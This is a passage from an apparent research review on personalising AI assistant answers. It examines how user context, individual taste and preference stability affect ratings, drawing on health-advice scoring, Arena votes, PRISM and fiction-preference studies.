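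These clients were invented, and professionals had designed some of them to be at risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) instead used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 real users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These histories included 15,555 conversations about health. For each of these conversations, an AI model collected the lasting health-related facts the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic condition or money trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers from 1 to 7 with and without this profile. The comparison covers the 5,657 conversations that had a profile.

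With the profile, the average score fell by 0.58 to 0.73 points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or below, while only 6 to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The biggest change was in fitness and lifestyle coaching, where scores fell by more than a point and the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest rise in high-risk share, 14 to 24 percentage points. Questions about symptoms and existing conditions changed less, partly because they had already looked risky without the profile.

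This pattern supports the missing-context explanation. An outside judge can usually tell from a question about a symptom that something is wrong, but a request for a workout plan could come from anyone. The fact that would change the verdict, such as recent surgery, is in another conversation the judge never sees.

Some of the drop may not come from relevant facts about the user. Scores can change when a model judges the same text again. With the profile, 12 to 14% of conversations scored higher and 34 to 41% scored lower. If chance moved as many scores down as up, between 20 and 30% of conversations scored lower for another reason. About half of the health conversations were clearly about the user's own health, so in some of the others the model may have applied the user's profile to advice meant for a child or parent.

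A profile may also make a judge more cautious whatever it contains. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalised dialogue, controls for this with scrambled profiles. An evaluator compared answers written with the help of a user's profile with answers written without it. The evaluator preferred the unpersonalised answer 62.5% of the time when it saw no profile and 54.8% of the time when it saw the user's true profile, a drop of 7.7 points. With a scrambled profile, the drop was 57% smaller. This suggests that about 4.4 points came from facts that fitted this user and 3.3 from having any profile to read. If the health scores behaved the same way, the right facts would account for 0.3 to 0.4 points of their drop. The tasks differ too much to apply that correction directly, but the health studies need the same control.

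Neither health study asked users to rate answers, so the studies show that a person's background changes which advice is safe but not whether it changes which advice they would choose. Someone who wants to lose weight before a wedding may prefer the fasting plan despite having an ulcer. An outsider who rejects the plan because of the ulcer would then disagree with the user more than one who didn't know about it. Knowing someone's circumstances can therefore improve an outsider's judgment while increasing their disagreement with the user.

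Still, these studies suggest which users outsiders are most likely to misjudge. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to different kinds of people. It rated them most relevant to Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings on a small sample matched this pattern fairly well for age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28). An outsider who imagines an average user will judge reasonably well for people close to that average and worse for everyone else.

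### When the facts are wrong or beside the point

Outsiders who are given context about the user may still disagree with the user because the facts are wrong or irrelevant, because they can't apply them, or because the choice depends on a taste that facts can't convey. We can't tell from a low agreement rate alone which of these happened, and the remedies differ.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) show in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that the facts a model infers about users are often unreliable. They had a Llama model read real users' past chatbot conversations and list lasting facts about each person, then asked three raters to check the lists. The share of facts that the raters doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for these conversations than for artificial ones. Just over half of the doubtful facts generalised from too little evidence, such as the claim that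 a user "is learning French" because of one translation request. Others mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

Facts can also be true but irrelevant. The researchers paired facts about users with new requests and asked three people and five AI models which facts should affect the answer. The people agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.43), so there is no exact standard for relevance, but each person marked about 20% of the facts, while the models marked 40 to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining how a musical mode differs from a scale.

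In the last stage, five AI models wrote personalised answers using only the facts that most of the raters had marked as relevant. The raters compared each one with a generic answer on a five-point scale, and in 54.6% of cases they judged the personalised answer no better. This figure includes cases where they had no preference, so it doesn't mean the facts usually made answers worse. The average rating was 3.18, where 3 is neutral, which slightly favours the personalised answers.

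This is weaker evidence against the missing-context explanation than it first appears. The raters knew facts they considered relevant and still saw little benefit, but they were themselves outsiders. The people whose facts the models used never saw the answers, and Zhang, Liu and August say that ideally those people should be the judges. Someone with asthma might value a sentence about breathing that a stranger finds unnecessary. The requests also came from a separate collection, not from these users, so nobody in the study had a reason for asking them.

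I take the result mainly as evidence against using whatever facts a system happens to have. The missing-context explanation is about what a person had in mind when asking, which often doesn't include a remark from an unrelated conversation months earlier. Health is an exception because a chronic illness affects advice on many subjects, such as exercise and diet. That may be why old facts changed so many of the health scores but made so little difference here.

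### Facts an outsider can't apply

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people informally test AI models on their own tasks, and automated this testing for programming. To check the AI judges, they had six graduate students compare pairs of answers on behalf of an invented user, either a beginner who likes detailed explanations or an advanced developer who likes concise technical ones. Some of the programming problems kept their original wording, while others had been rewritten by an AI model to include what that user would ask for. Two students chose the same answer 94% of the time on the original problems and 40% of the time on the rewritten ones.

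The students read the description of the user in both conditions. The conditions differed in the amount of detail in the request and, as a result, in the answers, so this does not compare informed with uninformed outsiders. If anything, the 94% suggests that a short description can be enough when it clearly favours one answer. These comparisons were probably easier than average, though, because the researchers had chosen ones on which at least two AI judges agreed.

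Several things could have lowered agreement. The rewritten problems produced longer answers, and the students said they sometimes skimmed these and relied on rules of thumb. They also had trouble judging requests they didn't share or fully understand, such as a particular analysis of how a program's running time grows. More requirements also create more trade-offs. If a developer asks for short functions and an analysis of running time, and one answer has better functions while the other has a better analysis, two raters who understand the request can still disagree about which matters more.

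Agreement may also have been low because the two answers were closer in quality. When a problem says nothing about the user, the choice can be easy because one model happens to write for beginners and the other for experts. Once both models know who is asking, both answers should suit that person. Malaviya and colleagues saw signs of this. When the models as well as the raters knew the context, the share of comparisons that ended in a tie rose in all three contests, in one from 4% to 20%. If so, low agreement would mean that context had improved both answers, not that it had failed to help the raters.

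The 40% is also very uncertain. It is an average over pairs of students, with a standard deviation of 43 points. The published counts fit ten rewritten problems, one judged by all six students and nine judged by only two each. Six students form 15 pairs, so the first problem would have supplied 15 of the 24 comparisons. If the students split three to three on it, 6 of those 15 pairs would agree, which is 40%. One divisive problem could therefore account for most of the drop, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

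*EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy in AI models, also warns that raters who stand in for an elite climber or a person with a rare disease rely on stereotypes. A rater may know that the user has the disease but not which comforting remarks such patients are tired of hearing. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but its warning suggests recruiting raters who share the user's background instead of describing that background to strangers.

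Raters can agree because they apply the same stereotype. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), people judged answers on behalf of famous figures. They were instructed to assume that each figure would like answers supporting that figure's views, and not to "overthink" whether the person might want to hear the other side. Their agreement was moderate, with coefficients that averaged 0.4 to 0.6 and varied widely. Since nobody asked the famous people, this shows that raters can follow a rule about someone but doesn't show that they know what the person wants.

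AI judges have a similar weakness, which matters because they produced all the health and money scores. On the examples that people got right 95% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo chose the intended answer only 75% of the time when it had to work out from a story what the user needed. Pitis and colleagues also told AI judges that a request called for deliberately bad answers, which made the worse of two answers the correct choice. On one collection, a small Llama 3 model still chose the normally better answer 87% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 31% of the time. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) reports a milder effect. AI judges that were given a description of the user often moved from a clear preference to a tie, perhaps because the description made them doubt their first choice without helping them make a better one.

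### Taste that no fact conveys

If outsiders know the right facts and can apply them, taste may explain the disagreement that remains. Malaviya and colleagues' informed raters still disagreed about half the time. In *Re-Centering Humans*, the three raters used the same facts to compare personalised and generic answers, but their weighted kappa was only 0.31.

Some of this disagreement is noise, however. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only about two times in three, so the shortfall from full agreement doesn't measure differences in taste alone. None of the context experiments asked informed raters to judge the same answers again, which would show how much of their disagreement came from raters' own inconsistency.

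Outsiders can also judge by another person's taste if they are told what it is. The students who judged for the beginner and the developer were told what each one liked, and on the original problems they agreed 98% of the time about which answer had the more suitable tone and style. The experiments are harder to interpret because a profile can mix background, such as being new to programming, with stated likes, such as detailed explanations. Researchers could separate the two by giving one group of outsiders only the goal and background, and another group the stated likes as well.

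Users can't put some of their tastes into words. *Diverging Preferences* includes the request, mentioned earlier, for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". If we told a rater that the user loves the poem, is cooking for six and wants to make the guests laugh, the rater would reject a recipe that serves two or has no jokes, but still wouldn't know which of two competent parodies the user would find funnier. The rater would also need to know what the user had laughed at before, and even that would help only if the user's sense of humour is fairly constant. Context probably helps least with requests like this one and most with advice that could harm a particular person, although no study here compares the two directly.

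## How widely tastes differ among people

Psychologists can show that people have lasting tastes by asking the same people to rate the same things twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. Private taste, where individual women consistently liked particular paintings more or less than the others did, accounted for 47% of the variation in the painting ratings. Shared taste, where some paintings were more popular with everyone, accounted for 16%, and 23% was error, which includes changes of mind between sessions. For faces, private taste accounted for 26% of the variation and shared taste for 45%.

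The other women had to rate each item as people in general would. For paintings, the share due to private taste fell only from 47% to 38%, so these women disagreed about what others like almost as much as the first group disagreed about what they liked themselves. Hired raters who judge AI answers on behalf of a typical user may also disagree about what that user would like. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a similar result for voices. Private taste accounted for 59 to 75% of the stable variation in how much listeners liked a voice, depending on the style of singing or speech.

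Private taste probably matters less for AI answers than for abstract paintings, because the answers usually have a task to perform and facts to get right. None of the three large collections described earlier (PRISM, Community Alignment and Arena) has people judge the same answers twice, so researchers have had to estimate tastes in AI answers less directly.

### Estimating tastes from Arena votes

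Fradkin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that tastes in AI answers differ. They analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes on answers by 105 models. They recorded thirteen features of each answer: its length, reading ease, and number of headers, bold phrases and two kinds of list; whether it contained a table, emoji or a link; whether its tone was positive or negative; and whether its wording was assertive or tentative. An AI judge also scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

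They then assumed that each voter gives an answer a value, which economists call utility. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

V = Σ wₖxₖ − c·L(s) + m.

Here xₖ is how much of feature k the answer has, and wₖ is the weight the voter gives that feature. The accuracy score is s, L(s) is the value lost when s is below a perfect 10, and c is how much the voter cares about accuracy. The last term, m, is a bonus or penalty for the AI model that wrote the answer. It accounts for qualities the features don't measure.

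Each weight wₖ is the sum of an average for all voters, an adjustment for the request, and a personal deviation. Three scores calculated from the text of the prompt determine the adjustment. The personal deviations follow a bell curve, and the researchers estimate how wide it is for each feature. A voter who doesn't reject both answers picks answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

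which is 50% when the values are equal and 73% when A is worth 1 more than B.

Suppose someone asks which of three phones to buy and gets two answers. One has a comparison table and scores 7 for accuracy, and the other has no table and scores 10. They are otherwise equal. For the average voter, the table adds 0.16 to the first answer's appeal and the lower accuracy subtracts 0.29, so that answer is 0.13 behind and the voter picks it 47% of the time. For a voter whose liking for tables is one standard deviation above average, the table adds 0.94, and the voter picks that answer 66% of the time. For a voter one standard deviation below average, the table subtracts 0.62, and the figure falls to 29%.

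We can estimate how widely tastes vary without following individual voters, because varied tastes change the vote totals. Suppose two answers and the "both are bad" button are equally attractive, so each gets a third of the votes. We then add a table to both answers. If everybody gave tables a weight of 0.16, the share of "both are bad" votes would fall to 30%. If the weights had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.78, the share would fall only to about 32%, because people who dislike tables would now dislike both answers. Detecting such a small difference takes a great many votes.

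Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mostly at the low end of the scale. The average voter has a 73% chance of picking an answer scored 7 over one scored 3, but only a 57% chance of picking a perfect answer over one scored 7. People also differ in how much accuracy matters to them, and the model estimates that 16% of voters give it no weight. Some of this difference may come from mistakes by the AI judge, since a second judge often disagreed with its middling scores.

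### From an average and a spread to a share of people

If people's weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of people whose weight is below zero is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For tables, μ is 0.16 and σ is 0.78, so the share is Φ(−0.21), or about 42%. These people prefer an answer without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table.

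The table below shows the same calculation for other features. Its last three columns show how often a person would choose the answer that has the feature or, for length, the answer that is one standard deviation longer.

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Share who prefer the answer without it | Average person | Person one standard deviation below | Person one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
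| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 54% | 35% | 72% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 52% | 29% | 75% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% | 49% | 17% | 81% |
| Greater length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 52% | 67% |

People are split almost evenly on whether they like emoji in answers, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. These figures include people with only a slight preference. Just under a quarter of people dislike tables enough to choose the answer without one at least 60% of the time.

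An average effect would hide the split over emoji. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used about 127,000 French-language votes to estimate that one standard deviation more emoji raises an answer's odds of winning by 3.3%. This small effect could mean that almost everyone likes emoji a little, or that some people like them and others don't, with the first group slightly outweighing the second. The English votes suggest the second explanation, although the two studies cover different voters and measure emoji differently.

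If the three prompt scores are unrelated to each other, the published estimates imply that the weight on length has a standard deviation of about 0.31 between requests and 0.30 between people. For tables, the corresponding figures are about 0.26 and 0.78. So how long an answer should be depends about as much on the request as on the person asking, while a liking for tables seems to depend mainly on the person.

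### What it would be worth to know someone's tastes

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate an assistant that chooses answers to suit each user. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts and drew 1,000 imaginary users from the estimated range of tastes. As a baseline, every user got the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for users on average. Choosing the answer that would most please the average user for each prompt won 54% of the time against this baseline. Choosing with full knowledge of the user's tastes as well won 65% of the time. (If the chosen answer was Gemini's own, it counted as half a win.)

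Some of this gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. When all ten answers came from Gemini instead of ten different models, choosing by prompt won 56% of the time, and choosing by prompt and taste won 61%. Knowing a person's tastes therefore helps even when choosing among one model's drafts, but it helps more when the answers come from different models.

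If each user could use only one model, the best choice for 53% of users would differ from the general favourite. That share falls to 27% if users differ only in their tastes for the thirteen features, and to 47% if they differ only in their response to three traits of the model itself: its benchmark score, how much text it can take in at once, and whether it reasons at length before answering. Voters on Arena can't see these traits, so they are presumably reacting to something in the answers that goes along with the traits and that the features don't capture. If so, a good part of the estimated taste is for qualities nobody has identified.

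Telling Gemini what a user likes worked about as well as choosing among ten models. With up to four plain instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emoji, its answers won 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement from these instructions, and the choice model raises an answer's score for including a link even if the link doesn't work.

### How much of the spread is lasting taste

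The 65% is a prediction, because no people voted on the chosen answers. The model that estimated the tastes also generated the imaginary users and scored the results for them, so if it overstates how much tastes differ, it overstates the gain too. In a check on simulated votes with known tastes, the method recovered the larger standard deviations to within about 5%. It therefore works when its assumptions hold, but they may not hold for real voters.

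One assumption behind these estimates is that every vote is independent. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's preferences between votes. Someone who likes tables on Monday and dislikes them on Friday widens the estimated spread just as two people with opposite tastes would. If half of the estimated variance came from such changes within people, the standard deviation of lasting taste for tables would be 0.55, and 39% of people would have a lasting dislike of them, down slightly from 42%. The share who consistently prefer shorter answers would fall from 9% to about 3%. If all the variance came from changes within people, nobody would have a lasting dislike of tables.

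Differences in people's unstated goals and background can also look like differences in taste. The same person may want a table when comparing phones but not when asking about a sick dog. The three prompt scores stand in for every difference between requests, so any difference they miss can end up in the estimated spread between people.

The shares also depend on the assumption that weights follow a bell curve. Suppose 10% of people detest tables, with a weight of −2.18, and the other 90% mildly like them, with a weight of 0.42. The mean is still 0.16 and the standard deviation still 0.78, but 10% of people dislike tables instead of 42%. Fradkin and colleagues tested other shapes for the weight on accuracy. A model with three groups of voters fitted the votes slightly better than their main curve, and put 35% of people at a weight near zero instead of 16%. The predicted gains from choosing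 answers to suit people hardly changed, so those gains are more reliable than the exact shares.

Most of the thirteen features are matters of style, so they can't show whether someone wants advice to be blunt, a story to end sadly or a reply to mention faith. About 38% of the prompts asked for information, 19% for writing and 16% for practical guidance, but the study doesn't estimate tastes separately for these groups. A wide range of tastes in formatting doesn't show how much people differ over advice. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people differed widely in the values they favoured.

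In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard ranking method and 0.04 with another. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to reflect most users' preferences. But 25 votes spread over 20 models give each model only two or three contests, so a model could top someone's ranking by winning twice. Personal rankings would therefore differ a lot from the overall one even if all 115 people had the same tastes, and the researchers don't estimate by how much. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 for the same votes also suggests that the ranking method strongly affects the result.

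### Fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, a study of creative writing, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 readers to choose the text they preferred in each of 100 pairs. Most of the texts were 150-word extracts from old and modern novels, stories posted online, and poems. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, an AI model had written one of the texts. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) averaged 0.14, ranging from −0.02 to 0.38 across the groups of three. An average of 0.14 means that two readers agreed about 57% of the time, if readers were seldom unsure and chose each side equally often.

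The noise formula given earlier implies that readers with identical preferences would agree as often as the actual readers did if they reported those preferences correctly 69% of the time. But no predictor could then guess their choices correctly more than 69% of the time. A language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 76% accuracy, which looks like good evidence of personal taste.

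That figure is too high, however, because Chung and colleagues trained each model for ten rounds, tested it on the same ten choices after every round, and kept the best result. Someone who guessed all ten choices by tossing a coin, and did this ten times, would average about 74% on the best attempt. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so picking the best round inflates the result less than it would with coin tosses, but this could still account for the whole margin above 69%. Logistic regression, a simpler method that involved no such selection, reached only about 62% when trained on a reader's own choices.

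The readers' stated tastes were also little help. Before seeing any texts, they had answered questions about how much they read, why, which genres they enjoyed, and how much they valued qualities such as rich language or a surprising plot. The best predictor based on these answers was right 63% of the time for new readers. Predictions based only on what readers like in general could be right up to 69% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the answers helped at all. People may be unable to fully explain their preferences, as Barreto and colleagues think, or the questionnaire may have been too short and the sample of 60 people too small.

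On the whole, the readers favoured suspense and vivid sensory detail, and disliked repetition and sentence fragments. When a pair contained a human text and an AI text, only six of the 60 readers chose the human one more often. Most readers had mild tastes that differed from person to person, while a few had strong ones, including one reader who liked dialogue far more than anyone else did. Chung and colleagues used an AI model to label the qualities in each text, so these descriptions are approximate. Most pairs also contained texts on different subjects, and no reader had asked for any of them, so a choice may reflect interest in a subject more than a liking for the writing.

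A smaller study gives better evidence that readers differ consistently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each judged the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, and the other from a model without that training. Two readers preferred the same story only 53.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But one reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs and another in 37%. If all seven had the same 55% chance of choosing that story, nearly all of them would choose it in about 42% to 68% of the pairs. Careless judging would move a reader's share towards 50%, so it can't explain the 80%.

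This doesn't show what these two readers were responding to. The reasoning models wrote shorter sentences, so the readers may simply have been responding to sentence length. The researchers add that the low agreement may partly reflect noise, fatigue, or a scale that doesn't separate similar stories well. An earlier study using the same scale found much higher agreement (a coefficient of about 0.72, against 0.07 here), but its stories differed far more in quality.

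Readers of translations also agree more when the difference is clear. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), pairs of readers compared human and machine translations passage by passage. They preferred the same version 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both considered one version significantly better.

### Shared and individual preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment

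If individual tastes are strong, a predictor that allows for them should beat one that treats everyone alike. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* describes a way to test this with people's real ratings. The method starts from a reward model, an AI model that scores answers, and uses its internal description e of each answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. The predicted score for person u is

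r = e · (d + dᵤ),

where d is a set of weights shared by everyone and dᵤ is that person's deviation from it. Both are learned from choices between answers. Setting every dᵤ to zero then shows how much the individual part contributes.

In Community Alignment, the individual part of the new reward model contributed nothing measurable. Among 200 people, half of whom had made at least 225 comparisons, the original reward model ordered answers correctly 64% of the time and the new one 67%, but removing everyone's individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for people with more than 200 comparisons each. For 60 newcomers, adapting the weights to their first few choices worked no better than using the shared weights. In PRISM, where people supplied far fewer ratings, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another person's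 weights did.

To test whether the method could detect individual tastes, the researchers also altered PRISM's data so that two groups of people had opposite preferences for one quality. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong, clear-cut division even with PRISM's few ratings per person. This makes it unlikely that PRISM's participants were divided in this way. The method might still miss weaker tastes, or tastes for qualities that the reward model's description doesn't represent well.

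They also found an error that made LoRe, an earlier method of personalised prediction, look far more accurate than it was. Its software stored the preferred answer as plain text but put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected one, so a predictor could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% when both answers were stored the same way.

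PRISM and Community Alignment contain different kinds of answer from the Arena, which may help explain why they show no individual effect even though tastes vary widely in the Arena votes. PRISM's 50-word limit left little room for tables or large differences in length, and Community Alignment's answers differ mainly in the values they express. Someone who firmly dislikes tables would have had few chances to show it in either collection. Some of the spread in the Arena votes may also come from changes of mind and unstated goals, which a person's past choices can't predict.

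Even when a taste is real, knowing it may barely improve the overall accuracy of predictions. Only 6% of the Arena answers contain a table, so at most about one comparison in nine is between an answer with a table and one without. If the estimated spread is all lasting taste, and a researcher could learn each person's taste for tables perfectly from their past choices, predictions on those comparisons would be about eleven percentage points more accurate when the answers are otherwise equal. Over all comparisons, the gain would be little more than one point.

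## Whether a person's tastes are stable enough to learn

Suppose a man scores AI answers in six conversations and gives the shorter answers higher scores in most of them. A developer might conclude that he likes brevity and shorten everything the assistant writes for him. This will please him only if his preference lasts, and the developer can know he has that preference only if six conversations are enough to distinguish it from chance. Even a preference that lasts for years can be undetectable in a few ratings.

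### How much of a taste lasts

Chen and colleagues looked for lasting tastes in PRISM, using the scores that 1,396 people gave to answers to their opening requests. The median was six conversations per person. They measured twelve features of each answer, including its length, its lists and headings, and any refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a score by comparing only answers to the same request. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100.

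They also split the weight that a person gives a feature into three parts:

w = average weight + personal part + conversation part.

The personal part stays the same in all of a person's conversations, and the conversation part changes from one conversation to the next. The table gives the standard deviation of each part for six of the features, after dividing each score by how widely that person's scores usually vary.

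| Feature | Spread between people | Spread between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Density of names and numbers | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the request | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The average weight on length is 0.23 on this scale, so a spread of 0.17 between people is large. If the personal parts follow a bell curve, about 9% of people usually prefer shorter answers. In any one conversation the conversation part also counts, which raises the share who prefer a shorter answer to about 17%. Most of those people usually prefer longer answers, so a developer who sees someone reward a short answer once would usually be wrong to conclude that the person likes short answers.

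Ten of the twelve features varied in importance at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Relevance was an extreme case, with its importance changing from one conversation to the next but hardly differing between people. The importance of lists and headings varied more between people than between one person's conversations, which fits the Arena estimate that a liking for tables depends mainly on the person.

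Some of the variation between conversations comes from the requests. People in general cared more about length when their request was long or the topic was controversial.

The lasting differences are probably real. Chen and colleagues simulated ratings from people who had no lasting differences, 100 times for each of four features, and the largest test statistic was 5.7. In the real data, the smallest statistic for those four features was 15, and the one for length was 103. The differences also don't seem to come from some people habitually writing requests that call for long answers, because how much people differed on length hardly changed when the model accounted for request length and type of conversation. But a second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length, so the evidence depends on the statistical model being roughly right.

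### How many conversations it would take

It is much easier to know that people differ than to know how a particular person differs. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights separately from each half. The correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.02 across the twelve features. Someone who seemed to like long answers in one half was hardly more likely than anyone else to seem to like them in the other.

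A weak correlation between the two halves is compatible with lasting tastes. When the researchers simulated people whose lasting tastes varied as much as the model had estimated, the correlation was only 0.044 for length and lower for the other features. It is this low because each half contains about three conversations with three or four scored answers, and because length is one of many things that affect a score.

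The Spearman–Brown formula, which is equivalent to the reliability formula given earlier for several raters, estimates how much more data would help. If one batch of data has reliability r, then k batches have reliability

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

For a reliability of 0.5, where half of the variation in people's estimated weights is real, the number of conversations must be multiplied by k = (1 − r)/r. If r is 0.044 for three conversations, k is about 21.7, so about 65 conversations are needed. This is my own calculation, not a result from Chen and colleagues, and it assumes that later conversations would be as informative as these. Six conversations give a reliability of only 0.08. If people's lasting tastes for length varied twice as widely as estimated, the simulated correlation would be 0.133, and about 20 conversations would be enough.

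Changes from one conversation to the next account for little of this difficulty. The weight on length varies as much between people as it does between one person's conversations, so a single conversation would give a reliability of 0.5 if it showed exactly how much someone cared about length that day. Reaching 0.5 takes about 65 conversations because the three or four scores from each one reveal little about any one feature. Researchers could probably learn a taste for length much faster by showing people answers that differ in length and little else. A daily user would have 65 conversations in about two months, but ordinary users almost never rate answers, so developers would still lack the scores.

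### What personal information adds to predictions

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which answers they will score higher. Their pooled model, which used no information about the individual, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how much that figure changed when they added such information or improved the pooled model.

| Change to the predictor | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
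|---|---|
| Add the person's requests for shorter, longer or differently formatted answers in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past liking for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own weights on the features | −0.02 |
| Add how important the person said various qualities were | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

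A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Only the gain from people's own requests was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not correct for making a dozen comparisons. Demographics probably lowered accuracy because the predictor picked up chance patterns in the people it was trained on that didn't hold for others. The better pooled model gained more because it could represent more complicated preferences that people share. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the scores themselves, though not of which answer would score higher.

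The requests came from comments that people wrote after each conversation. Simple text rules detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, but missed most such requests. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. According to the estimates, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have almost no preference for longer ones.

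A developer may therefore learn from a plain request what would otherwise take dozens of rated conversations to learn. But people's general statements about the relative importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity were almost no guide to how much they rewarded length.

### Asking the same person twice

Even a perfect record of someone's past choices is a limited guide if they would choose differently next time. Direct retests with AI answers are rare. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices. The researchers then considered choices based on a slight preference so inconsistent that they tested their models only on comparisons in which people had called one answer much better.

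Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for people who had happened to score answers to nearly the same request more than once. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training assistants on people's ratings.) They found 683 cases, and in 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that many ratings are "non-attitudes", which people give because they were asked and not because they have an opinion.

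But the 20% is a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves. The answers were the same in only 65 of the 136 cases, and in the rest the person may have thought one answer better. Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the request, answer and AI model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, but the researchers had only selected cases with a difference of at least 15, so we can't use them to estimate how often people repeat a score. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes, mostly because the content was too generic to have an opinion about. PRISM's participants also scored answers side by side, so the same greeting might get a lower score when it appeared beside a friendlier one.

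Their more interesting examples are answers that a person could reasonably see in two ways. One participant gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, this person cares about both balance and frankness, and which matters more depends on what comes to mind.

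The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues was a much larger retest, with 404 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 choices in each session were repeats, shown twice with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Depending on the choice, people departed from their most common answer about 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient, and least consistent when each patient had some advantages over the other.

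Those rates imply, by the noise formula given earlier, that people repeat the easiest choices about 89% of the time and the hardest about 68%, the same as for AI answers. This suggests that people often change their minds about AI answers because the answers are close, not because the subject is trivial.

The kidney study collected more data on each person, at least 180 choices, and models trained on one person's choices predicted that person better than a model trained on everyone's. The pooled model was of a different type, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. These choices were also easier to learn than tastes in AI answers, because only eight facts described each patient. Even so, the individual models made more mistakes on people who were less consistent. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose choices and apparent reasons both shifted than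 for people who were steady in both.

### Personalised models and the people they were made for

The most direct test is to build an assistant from someone's ratings and ask that person to use it. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, about two years after they had given their ratings. Each participant talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which:

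- an untuned version, an ordinary Llama model with no further training;
- a pooled version, trained further on all PRISM participants' ratings together;
- an individual version, trained on the same ratings but with a small set of extra numbers for each participant that steered the answers towards what that person had preferred;
- a profile version, a Llama model without further training that received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or also on their past ratings and conversations.

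After the conversations, participants scored each version from 0 to 100. The individual version scored 5.78 points higher than the untuned one, and the pooled version 4.33 points higher. Training on other people's ratings therefore provided about three quarters of the improvement, and individual tuning added only 1.46 points. That difference was statistically significant in the scores but not when participants ranked the four versions. The results were similar across topics, including emotional wellbeing, where we might have expected individual tastes to matter more.

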